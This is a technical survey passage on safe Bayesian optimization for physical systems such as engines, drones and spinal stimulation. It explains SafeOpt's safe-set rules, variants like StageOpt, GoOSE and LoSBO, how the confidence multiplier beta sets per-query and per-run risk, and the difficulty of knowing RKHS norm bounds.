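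If an input x is outside the reachable set, no input inside the set has a high enough value and is close enough to x to rule out a fall below T at x. Another function could be lower than the true one by ε inside the set, drop at slope L outside it, and be unsafe at x. An algorithm that knows only the slope limit L and the function's values to within ε cannot tell the two functions apart, so it has no grounds for certifying x.

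For example, suppose q falls in a straight line from 1.0 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 2, with T = 0, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and the seed at x = 0. SafeOpt can certify inputs up to 0.9 from the seed. At 0.9, q is 0.55, so the next step reaches 1.35, and the one after reaches 1.575. Each step covers half of the remaining distance to 1.8, where q equals ε and the expansion ends. On a pool with a spacing of 0.1, the expansion ends sooner, at 1.7, because the next step could extend only 0.05, less than the spacing. SafeOpt can therefore certify only 18 of the pool's 21 safe inputs (0 to 2.0), or 86%.

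SafeOpt's main theorem therefore uses the reachable set R̄_ε(S_0) as its benchmark, not the whole safe region. With probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe, and after a finite number of rounds the recommended input's value is within ε of the best value in the reachable set. The bound on the number of rounds increases with the number of reachable inputs, and halving ε at least quadruples it.

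In the tests on film ratings and on spinal stimulation in rats, each method was scored by the share of R̄_0(S_0), the reachable set with ε = 0, that it explored within 300 rounds. It was scored twice, once with runs ending at the first unsafe query and once with runs allowed to continue. When runs could continue, GP-UCB, which ignores safety, visited nearly all of the reachable set of films. It also recommended a number of films that the user disliked, so a method can score high on this version while making many unsafe queries.

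A method can also score 100% on this measure while missing a large safe area that cannot be reached from the seeds, such as one beyond an unsafe gap. In the synthetic tests, GP-UCB found higher values on average than the best safely reachable value, because it was free to cross unsafe regions.

### The pointwise rule as an optional extra

The claim that no algorithm can certify more holds only for algorithms that use the slope limit alone. A GP contains more information, and the 2015 paper includes an optional version of step 3 that uses it. In this version, x′ also enters the safe set if its own lower bound ℓ_t(x′) is at least T, regardless of its neighbors.

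This version can expand faster and is less sensitive to the choice of L. It may also certify inputs outside the reachable set, so the guaranteed number of rounds depends on the size of the whole pool. Sui and colleagues add that in practice one can set L = ∞, which disables the neighbor test and leaves only the pointwise test.

Later papers, including one by Li and colleagues, often credit the 2015 paper with only the pointwise rule. Li and colleagues' rule matches the optional version with L = ∞, except that they do not intersect the intervals. SafeOpt's theorem about how much a run will explore does not cover their rule.

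### Several safety variables and no Lipschitz constant

*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended SafeOpt to safety variables that are separate from the objective. An input enters the safe set if, for each safety variable, some input already in the set certifies it as safe. The certifying input can differ from one variable to the next.

They also dropped the Lipschitz constant L for practical use, because a wrong value makes the method either unsafe or needlessly slow, and because the kernel already encodes how smooth the function should be. Their practical safe set consists of the seeds plus every input that passes the pointwise test for all the safety variables. They proved that this set keeps the safety guarantee if the uniform bound holds, but they could not prove that the method eventually explores every input that can be safely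 reached.

Without the Lipschitz constant L, finding the expanders takes more computation. For each candidate, the algorithm adds a hypothetical measurement equal to the candidate's upper confidence bound, updates the GP, and counts how many new inputs pass the safety test.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this version on a small quadrotor drone, with √β = 2 and kernel parameters fixed in advance. In the first task, they tuned two gains of a linear controller and used the controller's performance as the safety variable. Performance never fell below the limit in 30 flights.

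The same choice of safety variable failed with a nonlinear controller. The performance score rewarded fast position changes, so the safe set spread toward aggressive settings, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. Performance drops abruptly at the settings where the drone crashes, and neither a smooth GP nor a moderate slope limit allows for such a drop. A second safety variable was then added, the highest angular velocity during the flight, with a limit of 0.5 radians per second. It gave warning before a crash, and the algorithm stopped expanding before it broke either limit.

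In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) went back to the neighbor test to recover the guarantee on exploration. They replaced L d(x, x′) with B d_k(x, x′), where d_k(x, x′) = √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))) and B is the function's *RKHS norm*, which measures how large and rough the function is relative to the kernel.

For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and variance 1, d_k is 0.48 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.89 at a distance of 1, and it never exceeds √2 (about 1.41). Over short distances it is close to the ordinary distance divided by the length scale, so B/ℓ replaces L, where ℓ here is the length scale. The user no longer has to guess a slope but has to know B, which is hardly easier. The experiments used an assumed value of B = 1, and the method tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation.

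### Expanding first, or only where needed

SafeOpt switches between expanding and optimizing from one round to the next. The two aims can compete badly when f and the safety variable have different scales, because the widest interval may simply belong to the quantity with the larger units. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, split the run in two. Their method, StageOpt, keeps SafeOpt's neighbor test and intersected intervals, but at first queries only expanders. Once the expanders' intervals are narrow enough, it runs GP-UCB inside the safe set. (The paper writes the multiplier √β as β.)

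The split also suits experiments in which the two quantities need different measurements. In the first stage of a clinical trial, researchers could ask patients only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and measure its effect on their muscles later. In tests on patients with spinal cord injuries, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found better stimulation settings.

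Mapping the whole reachable set first is wasteful if the maximum lies well inside it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, an add-on that avoids this for algorithms with no safety test of their own. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of inputs that the lower bounds certify as safe, and an optimistic set of inputs that could still be safe if the upper bounds were true.

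The underlying algorithm proposes an input from the optimistic set. If the input is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows the experiment. Otherwise, GoOSE queries safe inputs that could help certify the proposal, until the proposal either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the underlying algorithm must propose another input.

GoOSE approached the best safe value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions of one or two inputs drawn from a GP. The advantage was larger with two inputs, where the boundary is longer and more of it is irrelevant to the maximum. When a simulated Mars rover looked for a safe route to a target, GoOSE found its first route with 30% of the samples that a method without a goal needed. These experiments used the pointwise test with a multiplier of 3 (again β in the paper), although the theorem relies on the neighbor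 test.

A GoOSE run may certify only a small part of the safe region because the task requires no more, which makes comparisons by coverage harder.

### Recent uses

Searching for expanders exactly takes a lot of computation, because it considers every pair of an input inside the safe set and one outside it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, replace the search with a simple rule that queries the most uncertain input among those whose lower bound is just above the threshold. The rule finds the same input as a fuller search only under certain geometric conditions, and is otherwise a heuristic. They used it with the pointwise safe set to tune the controllers of an electric motor, and no run broke the hard limit on the motor's signals.

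*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses another shortcut, which needs neither the Lipschitz constant L nor imaginary readings. An input counts as an expander if it is not already a maximizer and is the nearest safe input to at least one input outside the safe set.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) applied the version of SafeOpt for several safety variables to simulated mobile-phone antennas. Each run started with ten data points from a similar antenna and found the best tilt about seven rounds earlier than without them. On a live network, a round could take a day. In one example, the added data gave the run three separate safe regions to explore from the start.

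Their formula for the safe set mixes up the two rules. It is the neighbor test without the term L d(x, x′), so x′ no longer appears in the condition. Taken literally, the formula would let a single safe input certify every other input in the pool. They presumably meant the pointwise rule, which is given in the text beside the formula.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms still use the Lipschitz constant, L. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) repeats a pessimistic and an optimistic neighbor test until neither resulting set grows, much as GoOSE does. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) takes a safe seed and a value for L and targets the most uncertain expander, as SafeOpt would. Because the agent must move from state to state, it takes the shortest path there that stays inside the pessimistic safe set.

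## Setting beta: the unsafe probability allowed per model and per point

Most practical versions of SafeOpt, like most SAL methods, keep the multiplier √β fixed during a run. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the multiplier from the safety proof with a heuristic, usually the constant 2. If the GP's predictions are right, a fixed multiplier caps the unsafe probability at each input.

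At the edge of the safe set, the threshold lies √β standard deviations below the predicted mean, so the unsafe probability there is Φ(−√β) = 1 − Φ(√β), which is the tolerance α.

| β | √β | α, the unsafe probability at the edge | Probability outside the band μ ± √β σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.275% | 4.55% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.135% | 0.27% |

If the tolerance α is chosen first, √β = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). This gives √β = 1.645 for a tolerance of 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.

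The last column is twice α because it counts both ends of the band. Plots of a GP often shade the region from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ, which contains the true value with probability 95.45%. Half of the remaining 4.55% lies above the band, where the safety variable is even further from its limit, so only the 2.275% below the band is dangerous. *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, 2024) matches two standard deviations to a required probability of 0.977. A user who wants a 5% tolerance but copies 1.96 from the 95% interval gets a 2.5% tolerance and a smaller safe set than intended.

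The two-sided figure matters only when the safety variable has both a lower and an upper limit. In one benchmark from Li and colleagues, for example, the safety variable of an engine with 13 inputs must stay between −1.5 and 0.5.

### A ceiling on each input

Li and colleagues set β = 4 in all their experiments and explain that each safety model then allows 2.275% unsafe tolerance. This is the most that the model may allow at one input, and only inputs at the very edge of the set reach it. With √β = 2, an input whose mean is three standard deviations above the threshold also passes, with an unsafe probability of 0.135%. At four standard deviations the probability is 0.003%. (These experiments use the standard deviation of a noisy reading, so the percentages describe the next reading and not the true value.)

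If the model's probabilities are right, the expected share of unsafe inputs in the safe set is the average unsafe probability of its inputs. For three inputs whose predicted means are two, three and four standard deviations inside the safety threshold, the average is 0.8%. The average over the queried inputs is likely to be closer to the allowed maximum, because SAL favors uncertain inputs, and these tend to lie near the edge of the safe set.

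Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer also warn that 0.977 is the probability for a point drawn independently at random, and that the points active learning chooses may be unsafe more often. In their experiments, they call a safe share of about 97.7% or more "satisfying" and a slightly lower share, still above 95%, "acceptable".

The effect of choosing points by the GP's predictions depends on how accurate the model is. If the GP is exactly right, the choice does no harm, because it uses only data that the predictions already take into account. If σ is too small in one part of the pool, the safe set extends too far there, and a rule that favors the edge of the safe set queries the inputs that were wrongly included.

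The formula allows α above 0.5, which makes the multiplier negative. Li and colleagues do not consider this case, since it would admit inputs that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses such a rule, admitting an input if its upper confidence bound clears the threshold. The paper argues that many real search spaces already exclude most bad settings, and that an optimistic test can reach separate safe regions. However, with an upper bound of μ + 0.5σ, an input that just meets the threshold has a 69% chance of being unsafe. This may suit a task in which violations do little harm, but it does not protect an engine.

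### The same rule in different notation

Sui, Berkenkamp, Li and their colleagues write the confidence band as μ ± √β σ. Other papers, including *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), write it as μ ± βσ. A band of two standard deviations therefore has β = 4 in the first notation and β = 2 in the second.

Mixing up the two conventions changes the risk considerably. If a user takes β = 2 from a paper without the square root and enters it in a program that applies one, the multiplier drops to 1.41 and the tolerance rises from 2.3% to 7.9%. The opposite mistake, entering β = 4 in a program that uses the number directly, sets the multiplier to 4 and the tolerance to 0.003%, so the safe set may hardly grow.

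A paper can mix the two conventions. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) defines the band as μ ± βσ but quotes a formula for β from work that puts β under a square root. If that formula gave 400, the band would extend 400 standard deviations on each side of the mean, instead of 20 as in the original work. The paper's results are unaffected because they use β = 2 throughout, not the formula.

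The SafeOpt library's documentation is also ambiguous, describing the parameter `beta` as a constant or function that "scales the confidence interval". This suggests that σ is multiplied by `beta` itself but does not rule out its square root. A user can check by computing (μ − lower bound)/σ at any one input, which gives the multiplier the program applies.

The letters for probabilities also differ between papers. In *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022) call the tolerance δ and require a safe probability above 1 − δ. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer use α for the required safe probability. Here are four settings in a single notation.

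| Source | Setting as written | √β | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | β = 4 | 2 | 2.275% |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | β^(1/2) = 2 | 2 | 2.275% |
| Kim and colleagues | β = 2 | 2 | 2.275% |
| Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer | α = 0.977 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

*Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* requires the safe probability to be at least δ. The paper introduces δ as a "small" number, but its advice to use a higher δ when a violation could badly damage the system shows that the intended values are close to 1. A small value such as δ = 0.05 would admit inputs that are 95% likely to be unsafe.

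### Several safety models

The tolerance α applies to each safety model separately, so the risk at one input grows with the number of models. If the J safety variables are independent, the probability that all of them are safe at an input in the safe set is at least (1 − α)^J. With β = 4, this minimum is about 93.3% for three variables and 79.4% for ten.

An input can reach this joint probability without passing every separate test, which matters if one limit protects against something much worse than the others. A rule that checked only the joint probability could admit an input with a 6.7% chance of breaking the most important limit, nearly three times α, if the other two were almost certain to hold. The separate tests prevent this and also let the user choose a larger √β for the dangerous variable alone.

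Without independence, the joint probability is guaranteed to be at least 1 − Jα. For three variables and β = 4 this is 93.2%, almost the same as the 93.3% under independence. The worst case occurs when the violations never coincide, for example if one limit fails only at high temperature and another only at low temperature. If the violations always coincide, the joint probability is at least 97.7%.

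Li and colleagues remark that their analysis still holds for dependent variables, because one can group them and treat the groups as independent. But a group of two variables can have an unsafe probability of up to 2α, so the formula (1 − α)^J does not hold with J as the number of groups.

With three models, the user can keep the total unsafe probability at an input to 2.275% by allowing each model a third of that, about 0.76%. This raises √β from 2 to 2.43 and does not require the models to be independent.

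### Many queries

A small risk per query also adds up over a run. If 50 queries are independent and each has the maximum unsafe probability of 2.275%, the chance of at least one unsafe result is 1 − 0.97725⁵⁰, or about 68%. For 100 queries it is 90%. If the queries lie further inside the set and their unsafe probability averages 0.5%, the chance over 50 queries is about 22%.

The formula can hold even though each real query depends on earlier results, so the queries are not independent. If the model is right, whether a query is unsafe depends on its sensor reading, and the test allows for sensor noise, then each prediction accounts for all earlier readings. When every query is at the ceiling, each has unsafe probability α whatever happened before, and the probabilities multiply as they would for independent queries.

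Berkenkamp and colleagues accordingly describe a constant β as roughly limiting the failure probability per iteration, not over all iterations. Their first drone experiment used √β = 2, which allows a failure probability of up to 2.275% per flight, and had no violation in 30 flights. If the risk were at that limit, 30 flights would still have about a 50% chance of no violation, so the result is weak evidence of whether the true risk was above or below it.

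Zimmer and colleagues give a simple rule for limiting the risk of a whole run. If the user accepts a probability δ of at least one unsafe query among the next N, the tolerance for each should be

α = δ/N

The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of N events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities, here N × δ/N = δ, whether or not the events are independent. In the paper's setting, a query is a whole ramp, so α limits the probability that at least one point on the ramp is unsafe. For single-point queries with one safety variable, the rule gives these multipliers at δ = 0.05.

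| Queries N | α per query | √β | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 15.1 |

The multiplier √β grows slowly because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. Going from 10 queries to 1,000 divides the tolerance α by 100 but raises √β only from 2.58 to 3.89. With J safety variables, setting α = δ/(NJ) covers them all. For three variables and 100 queries, this gives √β = 3.59.

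With a larger multiplier, the run takes more queries to cover the same distance. In the earlier example with one engine setting and a single seed measurement at x = 0, the safe set extends to x = 0.66 with √β = 2, but only to x = 0.42 with √β = 3.29. A larger N requires a still larger multiplier.

The rule relies on the strong assumption that the initial data are sufficient for the GP to quantify its uncertainty correctly. Zimmer and colleagues state this as the condition that, for every ν, the band μ ± νσ contains the safety value with exactly the probability that a normal distribution gives. Strictly, the test requires the lower tail to be correct by itself, and for ramps it also requires the correlations between points to be correct.

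Small tolerances make this assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose the true prediction errors are 25% larger than σ indicates. A nominal multiplier of 2 then acts like 1.6, and the unsafe probability at the edge rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. A nominal 3.29 acts like 2.63, and the probability rises from 0.05% to 0.42%, more than eight times the intended value. The stricter multiplier is still safer, but over 100 queries at the ceiling, the chance of an unsafe result is about 35% instead of the intended 5%. A guarantee that does not rely on this assumption needs a uniform bound, which requires other assumptions.

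Zimmer and colleagues did not test the rule at tolerances like these. In their main comparison on the fuel injection system, they planned 250 ramps and accepted an unsafe probability of at least 0.5 per ramp. Keeping the risk for the whole run to 5% would have required α = 0.0002.

### A check before the first query

The tolerance restricts a run only if the model treats unexplored inputs as unsafe. Far from all the data, the prediction returns to the prior, with mean m and standard deviation s. If

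m − √β s ≥ T

then every such input passes the test. In words, the threshold lies at least √β prior standard deviations below the prior mean. The safe set then includes most of the pool from the start, and an input drops out only when nearby readings give evidence against it.

For a GP with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, unseen inputs pass the lower limit T when T ≤ −√β. Li and colleagues exclude this case from their theory because they consider it of no interest for safe learning. Their benchmark, with limits of −1.5 and 0.5, avoids it at √β = 2. At √β = 1, every unseen input would pass the lower limit, and only the upper limit would exclude it from the safe set.

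Normalizing the data can create the problem unnoticed. Suppose the safety variable is a margin with T = 0, and an expert has chosen cautious seed inputs whose margins have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold to (0 − 1.5)/0.3 = −5. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the modeled probability that any unexplored input is safe is then nearly 1, only because the seeds were safe and had similar margins.

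One remedy is to scale the variable by its known physical range instead of the spread of the seed data. Another is to use a pessimistic prior mean. Zimmer and colleagues give their safety GP a prior mean of −2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, so that areas without data count as unsafe. With T = 0, a point in such an area has a 2.3% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for a prior mean of 0. This matters in their experiments because the tolerances are loose, and once α reaches 0.5, a point with a 50% chance of being safe passes.

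A pessimistic mean slightly slows exploration near the seeds. In the example with one engine setting, lowering the prior mean from 0 to −2 shortens the initial reach at √β = 2 from 0.66 to 0.53.

The check is worth repeating whenever the program refits the kernel, because refitting may change the prior standard deviation. With m = 0, T = −1.5 and √β = 2, a prior standard deviation of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, so unseen inputs fail the test. If a refit reduces the standard deviation to 0.7, the bound rises to −1.4 and all unseen inputs pass.

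## Setting beta for a guarantee over the whole run

SafeOpt's safety proof relies on a bound that holds for all inputs and steps at once, rather than a separate bound for each. The probability in that proof also has a different meaning.

### One fixed function and random noise

If a GP gives an engine setting a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, then about 2.3% of the functions drawn from the GP that fit the data so far are unsafe at that setting. A real engine has one temperature function, which is either safe there or not. If engineers repeated the whole run on the same engine, only the measurement noise and the resulting choice of queries would change. An engine whose temperature function is unusual under the GP could therefore exceed its limit in most of those runs.

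A uniform bound treats the safety variable q as fixed and unknown, so the only randomness is in the noise. It requires

P(|q(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ √β_t σ_t(x) for every input x and every step t) ≥ 1 − δ

For every safety function that meets the stated assumptions, the confidence band must contain the function throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, every input in the safe set is safe, so at most a share δ of runs can contain an unsafe query.

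Covering many inputs and steps does not in itself require a very large multiplier. A pool of 2,500 inputs and a run of 100 steps give 250,000 lower bounds. If q were a random draw from the GP, δ = 0.05 would allow an error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for each bound, and √β = 5.07 would be enough. But this guarantee is an average over functions, and it could fail badly for a particular function.

For a fixed function, the usual proofs assume a limit on its RKHS norm. If q is a weighted sum of kernel functions, q(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i), then its norm is

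‖q‖ = √(Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j))

The norm limits how large the function's values can get and how quickly they can change. With a prior variance of 1, |q(x)| cannot exceed ‖q‖. If the kernel is also squared-exponential with length scale 1, a function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another needs a norm of at least 1.52 when the inputs are 2 apart and at least 4.13 when they are 0.5 apart.

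### SafeOpt's original formula

Sui and colleagues set

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

and use a band of √β_t standard deviations on each side of the mean. They describe B as a bound on the RKHS norm, but their theorem requires it to bound the square of the norm, so a function with norm 10 needs B = 100. The theorem also assumes that the noise is bounded and averages zero whatever happened earlier in the run.

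The *information gain* γ_t is the maximum information that any t measurements can give about a function drawn from the GP. For a set of inputs with kernel matrix K, the information is ½ log det(I + K/σ_n²). It is larger when the inputs are farther apart, because each measurement adds more that is new.

If γ_t = 1, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 44,600, since log(200) is about 5.30 and its cube is about 149. The band therefore extends at least 211 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and B has little effect on its width. Even γ_t = 1 is a low value. In the earlier example with one engine setting and a noise variance of 0.01, a single reading already gives an information gain of 2.3.

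With a multiplier of 211, an input whose predicted mean is 1.5 above the threshold passes only if σ is below 0.0071. Reaching that σ takes about 200 readings at that input when the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and by then the multiplier would have grown well beyond 211.

Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably. They do not report the multiplier they used in their experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that Sui's group used a heuristic instead of the formula.

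### A bound that a program can compute

Later proofs have much smaller constants. The bound that analyses of SafeOpt now use most often, from Chowdhury and Gopalan in 2017, is

√β_t = ‖q‖ + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. With ‖q‖ = 10, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 1, the multiplier is about 13. But γ is a maximum over all possible sets of measurements, so it is hard to compute and makes the band wider than necessary.

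Fiedler and colleagues instead use a bound that follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2012. It replaces the maximum with the measurements that the run has actually made:

√β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ))

From here on, B bounds the norm itself, not its square. K_t is the kernel matrix of the measured inputs, and λ is the noise variance that the GP uses. Fiedler and colleagues call the whole multiplier β_t. Their preprint also includes a version with the log-determinant doubled, which gives a wider but still valid band. A program can evaluate the formula at each step, and the determinant takes little time to compute for the few dozen queries of a typical run.

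The bound holds for any rule that chooses queries from past data alone, so a SAL method could use it as well as SafeOpt.

In the example with one engine setting, a single reading at x = 0 gave a margin of 1.5. With δ = 0.05 and R = √λ = 0.1, the multiplier is B + 3.26, where B is the norm limit and 3.26 is the noise part. The table shows how far the pointwise safe set extends with this multiplier.

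| Setting | √β | Lower bound at x = 0 | Safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 2 | 1.29 | 0.66 |
| B = 2 | 5.26 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| B = 10 | 13.26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| B = 20 | 23.26 | −0.83 | nowhere |

With B = 20, even the measured input fails the test. Raising the lower bound at x = 0 above zero would take three readings there, averaging 1.5. Lowering the confidence to 1 − δ = 0.8 would barely help, because most of the multiplier comes from the norm limit.

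### What the guarantee costs

Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often a band with √β = 2 contains the whole function. They generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with RKHS norm 10, using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings at random inputs, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise variance. On average, the function left the band at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures were concentrated in some functions.

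A confidence band can fail without causing an unsafe query, for example if it fails far inside the safe region. They therefore also ran SafeOpt, again with 100 functions of norm 10 and 10,000 runs per function. The safety threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below each function's average value. The slope limit was the function's true maximum slope plus 10%, so only a failure of the confidence band could cause a violation. They compared the fixed multiplier with the computed bound at δ = 0.01, using three values for the norm limit.

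| Multiplier | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, √β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computed, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the function's value at the algorithm's estimated best input, on a scale where 0% is the threshold and 100% is the function's true maximum.

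With the correct norm, none of the million runs had a violation, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed violations in about 10,000. The bound is therefore much more conservative than δ requires. As a result, almost a third of the runs could not start, and doubling the norm limit raised this to more than two-thirds.

In the row for B = 2.5, only 0.859% of all runs had a violation, but on the worst function 13.38% did. The guarantee applies to each function separately, so an average below the 1% limit is not enough to show that it holds. An engineer working with the worst function would have no way of knowing that in advance.

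With 10,000 runs per function, a measured rate of 28.62% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. That error is too small for the worst-function figures to be chance results of picking the highest of 100 values.

These tests gave the GP the correct kernel. The computed bound also depends on the length scale, because a function's norm changes with the length scale. When Fiedler and colleagues made the GP's length scale four times too long, violations occurred even though the norm limit was correct for the original kernel. Making it five times too short reduced performance instead.

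### Why the norm is hard to know

Requiring a finite norm is a mild condition, since Sui and colleagues note that every function on a finite pool has one for a wide class of kernels. The difficulty is that the algorithm needs a specific number for the norm.

For many kernels, the norm can be written as a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with high frequencies counting more, so rough functions have large norms. But an engineer who knows the physical limits of an engine still cannot turn that knowledge into a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has derived B from prior knowledge.

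Measurements cannot prove an upper limit on the norm. In the earlier example, values of 1 and −1 at inputs 0.5 apart prove that the norm is at least 4.13, but not that it is at most 5, because the function might have a narrow dip between the measured inputs. Noise makes even the lower limit uncertain. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* reviews methods for estimating an upper limit and finds that they either are heuristic or give guarantees that hold only on average over functions.

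A very large B does not help either, because the run may never start. Without a sense of typical norms, a user also cannot tell whether a B of 20 is cautious or reckless. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the norm when every violation is harmful. In such cases the user cannot try several values first, because B has to be right before the first query.

### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

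Their alternative is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It uses the GP to decide which safe input to query but not to decide which inputs are safe. The safe set depends only on the slope limit L, familiar from SafeOpt's neighbor test, and on E, the largest error that a reading can have. After a reading y at input x, LoSBO adds every input x′ that satisfies

y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ T

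The proof uses the same argument as the neighbor test, with y − E in place of the lower confidence bound. The noise never exceeds E, so the true value at x is at least y − E. Between x and x′, the true value can fall by at most L d(x, x′). Since the seeds and all later additions are safe, every query is safe.

Suppose the reading at x = 0 is 1.5, T is 0, L is 2 and the noise never exceeds 0.3. LoSBO certifies every input within (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6 of x = 0. In the same example, SafeOpt's neighbor test with √β = 2 reached 0.64.

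If both limits are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ. A wrong kernel or length scale can make the search less efficient but not unsafe. The multiplier √β now affects only the choice of queries, so the user can change it freely, even during a run.

The guarantee applies to true values, not sensor readings, so noise can still push a reading below T. If such a reading would trigger an emergency stop, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit. The true value at every newly certified input then exceeds T by at least the noise limit, so readings there do not fall below T.

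LoSBO also has a weakness with noisy sensors, because it always subtracts the full E, however many readings it has taken at an input. Repeated readings can help only if one of them happens to be higher, whereas a GP averages them, which reduces its uncertainty.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, only 0.018% of its runs never started, and its final performance was 90.90%. The proof already rules out violations, so only the other two figures are informative. Both were measured under favorable conditions, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the true function and, in their main LoSBO tests, kept the noise within 0.01. A looser slope limit or a noisier sensor would shrink the safe set. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee that it will eventually explore everything it safely can. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases,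 but never saw this happen.

The main objection is that the slope limit is usually unknown too, as *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* points out. Estimating it from data requires queries, which must also be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* answers that a slope limit has a clear physical meaning and that engineers can sometimes derive one from physics or detailed simulations, but accepts that they have to judge each case separately. LoSBO still assumes less than SafeOpt's original proof, which needs both a slope limit and a norm limit. However, no finite slope limit covers an abrupt drop like the one in the drone experiment.

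Fiedler and colleagues also made LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO for problems with more inputs. LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls, one around each measured point, so a standard optimizer can search each ball without a grid. On functions of one input, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the computed bound. They also ran it on functions with up to ten inputs.

### Bounds from simulated noise and simulated functions

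Two recent methods replace parts of the mathematical bound with simulation. The method by Tokmak and colleagues does this for the noise. Standard bounds assume that the noise has thin tails and the same size everywhere, but radar readings, for example, can have occasional very large errors. Their method instead assumes that a program can draw samples from the noise distribution, though it still needs the RKHS norm.

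At each step t, the program draws m_t noise values and records the largest absolute value, e_t. With λ again the noise variance used by the GP, the multiplier, which they call β, is at most

B + √((e_1² + … + e_t²)/λ)

With one function and the settings in the paper, the method needs 71 noise samples at step 1 and 158 at step 100. Simulating this many values takes almost no time for common distributions. However, the band is wider because the formula adds up the sizes of the errors without letting positive and negative ones cancel. If each e_t is 2.5 times the noise standard deviation and λ equals the noise variance, the noise part reaches 25 after 100 steps. A larger λ, as used in the test on a simulated robot arm, reduces the noise part.

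The paper's theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, provided the simulated noise samples are representative, which they are with confidence 1 − κ. The experiments used ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. However, the result the theorem relies on limits the chance of an unusually large error only at each step separately. A 10% chance per step would allow about 20 such errors over 200 steps, so the 90% figure for the whole run does not follow. One large error does not necessarily invalidate the band, because the other errors are usually well below their limits, but the proof does not use this fact.

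In one test, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the input. A standard bound with R = 10⁻⁵ led to a violation, while the new method stayed safe. The noise at an input of 0.5 had a scale of about 0.1, far larger than R, so the test shows the danger of a badly wrong noise assumption more than the advantage of the new method.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from 2026, also removes the norm limit. It assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution that a program can sample. The user builds this distribution by giving random weights to fixed basis functions, some of which may have sudden jumps. At each step, the program draws many functions and adjusts each one to match the data minus simulated noise. The band at each input runs from the lowest to the highest value of these adjusted functions.

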